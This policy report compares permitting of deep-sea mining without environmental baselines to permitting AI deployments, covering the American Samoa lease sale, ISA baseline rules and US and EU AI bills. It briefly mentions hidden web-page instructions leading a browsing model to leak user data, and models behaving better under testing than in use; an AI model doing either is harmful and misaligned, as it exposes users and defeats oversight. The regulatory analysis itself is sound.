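# Permitting high-stakes AI deployments when baseline knowledge of harms is missing

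## The missing-baseline problem in deep-sea mining and AI

Before permitting an activity that might do serious harm, such as selling a drug or opening a mine, a regulator normally compares the activity's expected effects with current conditions. The missing-baseline problem arises when nobody has measured those conditions. The regulator then cannot estimate how much harm the activity is likely to add or, if conditions later worsen, show that the activity was the cause. Regulators of deep-sea mining, the extraction of metal-bearing rock from the ocean floor, have faced this problem for decades. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, as companies use AI systems where mistakes could hurt many people and few records exist of how things went before.

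### An application for the seabed off American Samoa

According to gCaptain's *U.S. Launches First Deep-Sea Mineral Lease Evaluation in 30 Years*, the mining company Impossible Metals asked the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management on 8 April 2025 to hold a sale of mineral leases off American Samoa, a US territory in the South Pacific. The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council's *Deep Sea Mining Concerns in American Samoa* (2025) describes a public meeting held by the territory's government in June, where the government's task force on mining pointed to the lack of comprehensive environmental studies.

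In March 2026, the oceanographer Astrid Leitner reported almost no baseline data for the area in *Major Gaps in Fundamental Deep-Sea Science, Assets and Technology*, her written testimony for the House Science Committee's *Beneath the Waves* (2026) hearing. In all the waters around the territory, remotely operated vehicles had made three dives below 3,000 metres and autonomous vehicles two below 5,000, none of them in the proposed lease area. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had by then begun a $20 million survey of the surrounding federal waters, but according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Explores Deep Sea Mining in American Samoa*, the survey was meant to help locate mineral deposits.

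The sale went ahead anyway. In February 2026 the National Marine Fisheries Service, whose opinion the law requires where protected species may be at risk, had concluded that the sale was unlikely to harm any. A federal judge threw out that finding on 16 November. *Federal judge throws out species approval for deep-sea mining sale* (Velez Gonzalez, 2026) reports that the judge found the agency had assessed only the early survey work and had not tried to weigh what might follow, including mining. Her order did not forbid the auction, and three days later the government sold two twenty-year leases, covering more than 31 million acres, for $3 million each. The buyer was a different company, Wetstone U.S. Ventures. *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa in first sale* (Wieffering, 2026) reports that Wetstone may now survey the seabed and has the exclusive right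 to mine there if mining passes further environmental reviews. Opponents have brought three lawsuits.

Wieffering quotes the president of an offshore industry association, who credited "decades of environmental research and extensive assessments" with laying the groundwork for responsible development. That may be a fair description of ocean science in general, but it is hard to reconcile with a lease area that no deep-diving vehicle had visited.

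Still, it isn't clear that the regulator should have turned the company away. Interest from mining companies drives much of the research on the deep seabed, so a flat refusal may also stop the measuring. *The Urgency is Artificial*, deep-sea ecologist Andrew Thaler's (2025) public comment on the same application, proposes exploration-only leases that would last long enough to answer many of the open questions but carry no guarantee of a mining lease afterwards. The leases that Wetstone bought leave the decision on mining until later, but they already settle who will get to mine if it is approved.

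### The terms of the decision

A *baseline* is a measured description of conditions, including their natural variation, before an activity begins. Later change is measured against it. Suppose a survey finds 40 sea cucumbers per hectare before mining, and a second survey finds 25 afterward. If the count in undisturbed years stays between 38 and 42, mining is the likely cause. If it ranges from 20 to 60, the drop could be natural. A single survey before mining cannot show how much the count normally varies.

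This is why *Building Robust Deep-Sea Environmental Baselines* (2025), by the International Seabed Authority (ISA), asks for repeated observations across seasons and years. The ISA, the treaty body that controls mining of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, worries that without them people would blame every change on mining. Leitner worries instead that nobody could distinguish mining damage from natural change. Which of these happens depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

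That is a matter of the *burden of proof*, the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. For example, a company might propose to mine where no one has tested how the local animals respond to stirred-up sediment. The company loses if it must show that the sediment is harmless, but on the same evidence the objectors lose if they must show that it is harmful. The burden matters only in close cases when the data are good, but it can settle the whole dispute when there are hardly any data.

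The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that set up the ISA, lets the ISA close areas to mining where "substantial evidence indicates the risk of serious harm" (quoted in Pecoraro and Shah 2026, *Governance Challenges of Deep Seabed Mining*). Such evidence will rarely be available for seabed that nobody has sampled.

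At the ISA in July 2026, Vanuatu distinguished the "best available science" from "sufficient scientific evidence". The best available science about an unexplored plain may be very poor. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) records that delegates reached no consensus. One observer group objected that science never offers certainty. That is true, but a regulator can require enough data to detect, for example, a halving of a population without requiring certainty.

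A *permit* is official permission for an activity that would be unlawful without it. Wetstone has permission to survey, but it would break the law if it began commercial mining now.

The *precautionary approach* is the legal principle that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to guard against serious harm. Brazil appealed to it at the same July session. The ISA is trying to set environmental thresholds, which are measured values that trigger a required response, such as stopping work. There is too little data for some of these thresholds, and Brazil said precaution should guide the work in those cases. The principle does not settle whether to refuse the permit, attach conditions to it or allow a small trial.

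A *moratorium* is a formal suspension of an activity until stated conditions are met or a stated time has passed. American Samoa adopted one on seabed mining in July 2024, according to *Greenpeace slams Impossible Metals deep sea mining lease bid*, by the campaign group Greenpeace USA. The moratorium did not prevent the auction, because the leases lie in federal waters.

### Three kinds of ignorance

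"We have no baseline" can describe quite different situations, and more measurement does not cure all of them.

Sometimes people know what the harm is but not how often it happens. Leitner calls the destruction of animals in the path of a mining vehicle undisputed. It is unclear how many animals farther away would die in clouded water or under settling sediment, and she could cite only one study that had exposed a midwater animal to a simulated sediment cloud. Similarly, an AI system with access to someone's computer might delete the wrong files. People can foresee this harm without knowing how often it would happen in ordinary use. Finding out requires observing more cases and counting how often the harm occurs.

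Measuring harm requires agreement on what to measure. Mining will damage ecosystems, but that damage has no natural unit. Leitner warns that food webs and the interactions between species make it hard to choose good indicators, and that people may settle for uninformative ones that are easier to measure. Ireland faced this problem at the July session. It wanted thresholds for the loss of biodiversity and habitat but acknowledged, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, that gaps in knowledge hinder putting numbers on them. The same problem arises with AI. If relying on a model makes people worse at thinking problems through, one researcher might test how users perform unaided while another asks how confident they feel, and the two could get opposite results. Choosing a measure is partly a judgement about what matters.

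Assessors also miss harms that nobody has thought of. In 2024 scientists published measurements of "dark oxygen", oxygen production associated with the metal-bearing lumps that companies want to collect from the seabed. Other scientists dispute the measurements. Whether or not they are right, nobody drafting an impact assessment a few years earlier would have listed the loss of that oxygen, let alone recorded how much of it there was. (As Thaler points out, mining companies paid for research that led to the finding, which counts in favour of letting them explore.) Unexpected risks have appeared in AI too. While language models only answered questions, an assessor had little reason to worry about instructions hidden in a web page. Once models could browse the web and send email, such instructions could make a model leak its user's data.

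A baseline can't include a quantity that no one knew to record. Stored samples and detailed logs help a little because people can re-examine them later with new questions, and a way to stop the activity quickly also helps. A permit condition that only requires more monitoring will help a good deal when the frequency of a harm is unknown, but much less when no measure of the harm exists or no one has imagined it.

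### How seabed mining works and who controls it

Most commercial interest is in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. They lie on the seabed or half-buried in it, mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a vast region of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. To collect them, a company would drive a vehicle across the bottom, lift the nodules to a ship, separate them from the mud and seawater, and discharge the waste into the ocean. This would produce two clouds of sediment, one along the seabed behind the vehicle and another in the water where the discharge pipe ends.

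The nodules are also a habitat. Leitner estimates that half of the larger animals depend on them directly for survival or reproduction. Because nodules take millions of years to form, a regulator who permits mining by mistake can stop it but cannot replace the nodules already removed.

International Seabed Authority (ISA) rules divide deep-sea mining into two stages, exploration and exploitation. Exploration is the search for deposits, and in practice it includes sampling, environmental studies and tests of mining equipment. The ISA's nodule regulations define exploitation as recovering nodules "for commercial purposes", including building and running the mining, processing and transport systems. According to Pecoraro and Shah, the ISA had granted 31 exploration contracts to 22 contractors by November 2025, covering about 1.5 million square kilometres. It has granted no exploitation contracts,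 and no company yet mines the deep seabed commercially.

During exploration, International Seabed Authority (ISA) regulations also require contractors to collect baseline data on the areas they hope to mine. According to the ISA, contractors had spent about $414 million on these studies and made 270 research cruises by 2024. This arrangement funds the research, but it leaves the measuring to the contractors, who have the most to gain from a reassuring result.

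An applicant to the ISA needs a member state to sponsor it. The Legal and Technical Commission, which has 41 members, reviews the application, known as a plan of work, assesses the environmental effects of mining and gives advice. The Council, made up of 36 member states, then decides. Some seats on the Council are reserved for large consumers of the metals, large investors in seabed mining, large exporters of those metals and developing countries with special interests, and the rest are allocated by region. In July 2026 the Council extended three exploration contracts, as the Commission had recommended. The Assembly, which includes every member state, elects the Council, sets general policy and the budget, and must approve the rules the Council adopts. None of this applied to the American Samoa leases, which are within US jurisdiction.

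Exploration rules for nodules have existed since 2000, but exploitation rules were still unfinished when the July 2026 session ended. The International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026) shows that working groups were submitting revised proposals only weeks earlier. The Council left much unresolved, including the environmental objectives and the technical standards that are to accompany the regulations. By then, 46 states were calling for a moratorium or a precautionary pause (a shared decision to wait, with no fixed legal terms for resuming), while others complained about the delay.

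### Two AI deployments

Deploying an AI system means putting it into use. In this report, a deployment is consequential if the system's mistakes or misuse could seriously harm many people, or people who had no say in the matter. This definition doesn't depend on whether the law requires a permit.

A driverless car service is a high-stakes deployment with a nearly ready-made baseline. Its main harm is crashes, which police and insurers have recorded for decades, and exposure is easily measured in miles. A regulator can compare the service with human drivers in the same city, though the comparison needs care because many minor crashes go unreported and a fleet may avoid snow or fast roads. Rare harms also take a long time to show up. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death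 before its operator could claim a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence. But this uncertainty is only about how often the harm occurs, and driving more miles reduces it.

A general-purpose model, which is not trained for any single task, can work as an agent. Given a goal and access to email, a web browser and company files, it carries out the steps itself. It might pay invoices one day and rewrite a hospital's scheduling software the next. Its work has no standard unit comparable to the mile driven, since a thousand completed tasks might be a thousand calendar entries or a thousand bank transfers. There is also little record of human mistakes to compare with the agent's. Some countries make firms report data breaches, but hardly anyone counts how often office workers pay the wrong supplier, or misread a contract and say nothing. A regulator could learn that the agent makes a serious mistake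 once in every 5,000 tasks and still not know whether people doing the same work made more or fewer.

Measuring a baseline late is harder for office work than for the seabed. An ecologist who arrives after mining has begun can still survey an unmined plain some distance away, although Leitner cautions that even neighbouring areas differ too much for one to stand in for another. With office work, the comparison itself may disappear, because many people may already be working with an earlier model by the time a regulator thinks to measure how often they made these mistakes unaided.

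## Deciding what an AI permit should cover

A regulator has to decide what a permit covers before asking for a baseline. The American Samoa lease sale ran into trouble because the fisheries agency assessed the surveys but not the mining that might follow. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by assessing a model that only answers questions when the company plans to give it access to customers' bank accounts a month later.

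The scope of the permit also determines what someone has to measure. If the permit covers an agent that schedules hospital operations, the regulator needs to know how often human schedulers make mistakes. If it covers the training of a new model, it is much less clear what the baseline would be.

### What drug regulation relies on

Proposals for AI permits often take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine how well that model fits. They call the FDA's method *approval regulation*. The regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. A law that requires firms to test and report but gives no one the power to refuse permission is not approval regulation.

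The testing and the veto strengthen each other. A firm that needs approval has to run its trials the way the regulator wants, and it will usually test more than it would have by choice, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than the firm's own managers. Drug companies earn more from new products than old ones, so even a rich company has reason to keep the regulator's trust. This incentive probably exists in AI too, since customers tend to move to newer and better models.

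The arrangement works in medicine because the regulator can identify the product and the firm responsible for it, measure the risk with existing tests, tell when development and testing are under way, and stop most people from evading the rules. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether any of these conditions hold for AI.

The pill in the pharmacy contains the same molecule that patients took in the trial, so a regulator can combine reports from thousands of patients. An AI model can differ from one deployment to the next, because developers and customers *fine-tune* it, training it further on narrower material, and build software around it that supplies tools and instructions. Either can change what the model can do. If a hospital's version of an agent starts deleting records, the regulator has to work out whether a bank's version is likely to do so too.

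The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill on federal oversight of the most capable models, leaves open which changes to a model would require a new public report. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. But a developer would have to publish a new report on an existing model only after a "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how the model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would therefore have to know whether a change was risky before it could tell whether to assess the risk. The bill leaves the criteria to a new official in the Commerce Department, who would have 180 days to write them.

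A regulator could keep track of three AI developers, or a dozen, but not of every business that installs their models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders among developers. AI also has no equivalent of the trained and registered doctors who stand between manufacturers and patients in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell add that the businesses installing the models would be poorly placed to test them, because they often lack the developer's expertise and private information about the model.

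The tests are the weakest part of an AI permit. Drug assessors know that a new medicine may damage the liver, know how to detect the damage and can estimate how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet estimate how likely AI's serious harms are. Testers also tend to look for problems they have already thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, supervisors ran stress tests that did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during testing than in use.

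That was their view in 2024. In June 2026 an advocate of mandatory checks still wrote, in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the tests "don't exist yet". This is an overstatement, because developers do test for dangerous abilities. But there is no reliable way to estimate from a test result how likely harm is once millions of people have the model.

Drug trials also have the advantage that they can produce a baseline where none exists. A trial gives the drug to some patients and a placebo or the usual treatment to others, so the regulator learns what would have happened without the drug even if nobody had measured it before. An AI regulator that copies the FDA's veto does not automatically get a control group. It could create one for office work by giving an agent to some teams and not to others, but it could not do so for the risk that a model helps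 someone build a biological weapon.

Drug regulators can also see the testing happen. A US company must register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people, and hospitals and outside statisticians know about the trial. An AI developer can test a model privately and may not record everything. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

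*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The auditors may make testing more visible, but the agreement is voluntary. Large training runs are hard to hide because data centre owners can notice them, but modifying a finished model takes far less computing power and could easily go unnoticed.

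An AI permit is also harder to enforce than a drug approval. Insurers generally won't pay for unapproved drugs, which keeps the market for them small. Nothing comparable keeps people from using an unapproved AI model once a copy is available, and a developer in another country may face no approval rule at all. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think similar rules across countries matter more for AI than for medicine. They don't assume that the laxest country would set the standard, however. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, and Europe later moved toward the American standard.

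The FDA's method does not fit AI well yet, though Carpenter and Ezell leave open that it could. In 1906 the US government gained the power to inspect most drugs only after they were on sale, and Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell raise the objection that if AI regulation matured at the same speed, the worst harms might come first and be hard to recover from.

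### Training runs, models, releases, uses and companies

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model, and its own engineers use it for several months. The company then releases it. A software firm fine-tunes it for bookkeeping, and one of that firm's customers lets the bookkeeping version make payments. A regulator could require a permit at any of these points, or could approve the company instead.

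A permit for the training run comes earliest. The case for one is stronger in AI than in medicine because thieves could copy an unreleased model and run it, while a drug that fails its trials goes unused. But before training there is no model to test, so the regulator can examine the company's security and plans but has to guess at the rest. A training permit would also not cover the bookkeeping version, which might take a tiny fraction of the original computing power, or the access to payments, which need not involve any training.

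A rule about training runs needs a size threshold, and such thresholds become outdated. The July FRONTIER text would let the Commerce Department raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Raising the threshold makes sense if computing power gets so cheap that harmless models exceed it. But developers are also learning to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a threshold that stays fixed or rises will miss models that its drafters meant to cover.

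A permit for the model itself is most like a drug approval. It gives the regulator something definite to test, and if the company needs the permit before anyone uses the model, the rule also covers the company's own engineers. But this kind of permit doesn't account well for the tools a model can use. A model whose mistakes are harmless when it drafts invoices can empty an account when it is able to pay them. Fine-tuning is also difficult to handle. If every fine-tuned version counts as a new model, the regulator may face thousands of applications, most of them trivial, but if none of them counts, a developer can get approval for a mild version and sell a more dangerous one.

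Release is easier to identify because it happens on a particular day. The FRONTIER text defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. A company's engineers could therefore use a model for months before it counted as deployed. That is a serious gap if the model is writing the company's security software or helping to train its successor.

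A release rule does the most good for open-weight models, because their developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download and nobody can recall the copies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill, expressly covering these models, that would have barred release unless the developer complied with a federal testing programme. The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day. On this description, the bill stops short of approval regulation, because complying with a programme is not the same as passing its tests.

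Permits for particular uses work best when baseline knowledge of harms is missing. For example, someone can count the mistakes that hospital schedulers make now, and the regulator can then check whether an AI agent makes fewer. The permit also covers fine-tuning and new tools if they affect the approved job. But it would not cover the company's own engineers using the model unless the regulator listed software development as a use. Nor would it cover anyone who asks the released model for help with a weapon, because that person won't apply for a permit. The hospital would also be the permit holder, though it knows much less about the model than the company that made it.

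The last option is to approve the company. Its permit would remain valid when it changed models, so the regulator would not need to decide whether version 6.2 is a new product, and the permit could cover internal use from the start. The FRONTIER Act would move partly in this direction by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, a private organisation that assesses a company's procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, likes that it does not write detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date.

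A developer with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model, though. Under the bill, verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of each, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt anyone can supply those probabilities. Approving the developer also doesn't cover the changes that the software firm and its customer made later.

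The bill's tests of company size leave another gap. The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit apply only to "large" developers, which must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have had revenues above $50 million. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and uses its model only for its own research would be exempt from both duties, no matter how capable the model is.

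A permit needs to cover more than one unit because a regulator can most easily compare uses with a baseline, but the developer controls the model that people use. A permit could cover both by naming the company, the model, the tools it may use and the people who may have access, and by listing in advance the changes that need a new decision. That list would include connecting the bookkeeping agent to a payment system, but not correcting its spelling. Internal use would need its own rule because it starts before there are any outside users to name.

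Reviewing each change to a model would take more work than approving the model once. Developers change their products every few weeks, and a regulator with a small staff might end up approving most changes with little review. It would then do better with a short list of changes that need a permit, which it can enforce, starting with the publication of weights because that is the change it can't reverse.

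### Who can stop a release in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law that requires checks before an AI system goes on sale, regulates systems mainly by their use. It lists high-risk purposes, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit, and requires systems with those purposes to undergo a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. For most of the listed purposes, the provider carries out this check itself. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. The act puts separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models but doesn't require them to get official approval before releasing a model.

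Carpenter and Ezell treat conformity assessment as a control on market entry, distinct from approval regulation. Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, most of the high-risk duties applied from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

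In the United States, no federal statute requires approval before an AI model is released, but the government has held up releases anyway. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models and expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Later that month, OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

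The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the president, calls this a de facto licensing system. It notes that OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department use export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off public access. The group has a political interest in this description, but the facts appear to support it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also treats approval before release as the administration's current approach.

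OpenAI did not strictly need a permit, because the order did not make an unapproved release unlawful. The secrecy is the bigger problem for anyone worried about missing baselines, because outsiders can't tell what the officials tested, what they compared the results with, or what would have led them to refuse approval.

The administration has since added a public agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. The auditors due by the end of December come from this agreement. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

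Three states have passed laws on the most capable models, and these laws don't require approval either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says the laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), New York's law closely follows California's and requires developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents to state officials. On 6 July 2026, Illinois added independent audits, which Dunne (2026) says no other US jurisdiction requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in other states, such as Michigan, also emphasize published frameworks.

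AEI argues that this is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument has some merit, and incident reports may eventually give regulators part of the record they lack. But the reports arrive after people have been exposed to the model, and they count failures without showing how many tasks went well.

Congress has several stronger proposals but has passed none of them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act was in committee that month, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Its sponsors then were Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and three others. Since the November elections, Trahan has proposed a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The revision drops the July version's ban on states adding their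 own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

The July version let the government stop a model but did not require developers to get approval first. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. This power reaches further than a release permit because it also covers development and internal use. But developers could proceed until the Secretary acted, and the Secretary could act only on evidence of imminent danger, so a model would stay in use if nobody had that evidence.

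Two newer proposals would let the government decide whether an AI model can be released. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would require approval before an advanced model is released and would rely on independent organisations to check it. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, written by House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

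The SAFE draft comes closest of the three bills to covering the whole life of a model. It would even let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, independently of any particular release. Hashim and colleagues think it is the strongest of the three but criticise its timing, since most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A regulator could use the delay to measure how people do certain jobs now, although many of them will already be doing those jobs with AI.

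Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a September report that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was separately working with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill to let the government block certain unsafe models. The bill would override state AI laws and let companies challenge a decision in federal court. The senators had published no text by then, and Hashim and colleagues did not include the draft among the three serious bills they counted in early December.

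Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help bills such as Schiff's. Those bills will still need either the signature of a president who has so far preferred voluntary agreements or enough votes to override his veto.

### How far the seabed comparison goes

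No published work seems to compare seabed mining permits with AI permits at any length, so the comparison draws on two separate literatures. It also has some obvious weaknesses.

The most important difference between deep-sea mining and AI is that nobody yet mines the deep seabed commercially, whereas people already use AI on a vast scale. If the International Seabed Authority refuses a mining application, the nodules stay where they are. If a regulator refuses a new AI model, people keep using the old one, as OpenAI's ordinary customers did while GPT-5.6 was available only to the company's partners. The regulator therefore needs to compare a new model both with the model people use today and with people working unaided. The first comparison is easier, but if the regulator used only that one, a series of models could each look only slightly worse than the last while the total harm became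 large.

Mining also happens in a particular place. An ISA contract names a company and an area of seabed, the company needs a ship that others can see, and no other company can collect the same nodules. But copies of an AI model can run in many countries at once, and refusing a permit to one developer does not stop another from building something similar. Lessons about enforcement from seabed mining therefore apply poorly to AI, except perhaps to the largest training runs, which depend on large data centers full of scarce equipment.

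The two fields also move at different speeds. A developer might replace its model several times in the years it takes to complete a seabed baseline. The comparison still holds because an AI baseline doesn't have to describe the model. A count of how often hospital schedulers double-book an operating theatre remains useful whichever agent the hospital later wants to install. The slow part of the work is studying people and institutions, and a regulator can begin it before any company applies.

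A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it within hours, whereas halting a mine does not bring back the nodules already taken. This makes it safer to permit such a deployment on thin evidence, provided that someone would notice the harm in time. Publishing a model's weights is more like mining, because a later refusal changes very little once people have downloaded them.

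The comparison is more helpful on questions of evidence. Seabed regulators have had to decide how much measurement is enough, whether to trust data from the company that wants the permit, and what to do when the first stage of a project looks harmless but the later ones do not. An AI regulator will face all of these problems and have less time to think about them, because AI moves faster.

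## Specifying a baseline and judging whether it is good enough

Once a regulator has decided what a permit covers, it has to tell the applicant what to measure and then judge whether the measurements are good enough. The ISA has advised seabed contractors on what to measure since 2001, but it has made much less progress on judging the results. An AI regulator could borrow much of this advice, though it would have to develop its own test of whether the measurements are adequate.

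### What seabed contractors should measure

The International Seabed Authority's current advice, *Recommendations for the guidance of contractors* (2023), isn't binding, and a contractor can ask for an exemption from anything that isn't feasible at its site. A contractor that followed it would work out what mining could change, then decide where and how often to take samples and which unmined area to use for comparison.

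A mining vehicle stirs up a cloud of sediment. To predict where the cloud will drift, the contractor needs the speed and direction of the currents, the turbulence that spreads fine particles, and the amount of sediment already in the water. To predict how the cloud will affect animals, the contractor needs to know which ones live in its path and how much food normally sinks to them. The ISA also asks for the chemistry of the water and mud (including oxygen and metals), detailed maps of the seabed, background noise, and the rate at which burrowing animals mix the sediment.

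No single method catches every animal, so the contractor uses different methods for different sizes. Cameras record animals larger than two centimetres. The contractor collects smaller ones in boxes of mud, which technicians wash through a sieve with 0.3-millimetre holes, and the tiniest need a much finer sieve. Some contractors started with 0.25-millimetre sieves and may keep using them. Their counts will include animals that slip through the 0.3-millimetre sieves, so someone has to work out a conversion before comparing the two sets of counts.

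Sampling wherever the ship happens to stop could miss whole habitats. Where conditions vary, the ISA suggests dividing the area into habitats and choosing points at random within each. The contractor can then plot the number of species found against the number of samples taken. If the curve is still climbing steeply, more samples would turn up more species. The ISA also wants samples from three separate deposits, where they exist, and from the surrounding seabed. The sites should be far enough apart that sediment from mining one would not settle heavily on the next.

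Before a mining test, the ISA ideally wants the contractor to survey both the test site and the unmined comparison site at least once a year for at least three years. Some conditions change faster and need more frequent sampling. Many midwater animals swim up at night and down by day, so the contractor has to put nets out at both times. Traps moored in the water should collect a separate sample of sinking food each month.

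Three years may still be too short. *Evaluating the quality of environmental baselines for deep seabed mining* (2022) cites El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, as one of the slow cycles that affect the deep ocean. El Niño returns every two to seven years, so three annual surveys could all fall between events.

For a mining test, the contractor marks out an *impact reference zone*, where the test takes place, and a *preservation reference zone*, which it leaves alone. Suppose both zones have 40 sea cucumbers per hectare before the test. Afterwards the mined zone has 25 and the untouched zone has 34. The mined zone lost 15 per hectare, but it would probably have lost 6 without mining, as the untouched zone did, so the best estimate of the damage from mining is 9 per hectare.

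That subtraction works only if the two zones would otherwise have changed in the same way. The contractor can check whether animal numbers in the two zones rose and fell together in earlier years, which is another reason to survey both repeatedly. The untouched zone must also be far enough away to escape the sediment. If sediment reaches it, its animals decline too and the subtraction hides some of the damage. But a zone farther away is less likely to have the same animals. Many species in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone seem to have ranges of 200 kilometres or less, so the contractor may not find a site that escapes the sediment and has comparable animals.

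### How far the measurements fall short

In *Assessment of scientific gaps related to the effective environmental management*, Amon, Gollner and colleagues (2022) reviewed 306 articles and interviewed 42 people, including scientists, mining contractors and officials. They graded what was known about each topic, such as how populations are connected, for each region and type of deposit. Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Science Is Needed to Manage Deep-Seabed Mining and Minimize Its Impact* (2022) reports that the review found enough science to support evidence-based decisions in only two of 180 categories.

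The grades were expert judgements about whole regions, and the researchers could see only public information, so some contractors may know more about their own sites than the grades indicate. This is a fair objection to the number, but it does little to defend the contractors, because a regulator's critics can't check unpublished knowledge.

Even in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the best known of the nodule regions, Amon and colleagues estimate that roughly 70 to 90 per cent of collected species are new to science. Statistical estimates suggest that researchers have yet to collect 25 to 75 per cent of all the species at sites they have already sampled. They have caught most species of the smaller animals only once or twice. With so few specimens, nobody could tell whether mining had halved one of those populations.

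Naming the species is probably the cheapest part of the problem. The International Seabed Authority lists 436 named species for the zone. Under a recent grant scheme, it gave $270,000 to 16 taxonomy projects, which have described 190 new species, or about $1,400 per species. That can't be the whole cost, because someone had already paid for the ships, but the grants are tiny compared with the $414 million that contractors had spent on baseline studies by 2024.

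Spending more on research cruises doesn't guarantee a usable baseline, because a study can contribute to biology without helping a regulator make a decision. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026) gives the Commission's July 2026 assessment of 30 annual reports that contractors filed for 2025. The Commission praised several contractors for excellent science. But for many environmental studies, contractors did not adequately explain how the work would advance their baseline, and the Commission wanted clearer links to future impact assessments.

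The Commission also found that sampling effort varied between contractors, and it recommended more attention to measuring variation across locations and over time. Studies of life in the water column were still limited. Some contractors described next year's work so vaguely that the reviewers could not tell what they would do or where. A significant number had spent much less than they had planned, and many of those blamed the unfinished exploitation rules.

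Leitner told Congress that no prospective mining area has a complete baseline, not even the best-studied ones. How incomplete they are is hard to tell, because the ISA had no public criteria for judging a baseline when *Evaluating the quality of environmental baselines for deep seabed mining* appeared. The ISA's recommendations contain more than 100 requirements, but a contractor could address them all with too few samples to detect anything. During exploration, the Commission reviews an impact statement for "completeness, accuracy and statistical reliability" but cannot formally reject it. In 2021 one contractor, Nauru Ocean Resources, filed an impact assessment with no baseline data from the site, and supplied the data after outsiders objected.

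An AI regulator could avoid some of this by reviewing the baseline early. If it waits for the final application, the applicant will already have spent its money, and the regulator may feel pressure to accept whatever baseline exists. The same 2022 paper suggests using the ISA's existing five-year reviews to find gaps while contractors can still fill them. An AI regulator would have to hold such reviews months apart.

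### When the applicant does the measuring

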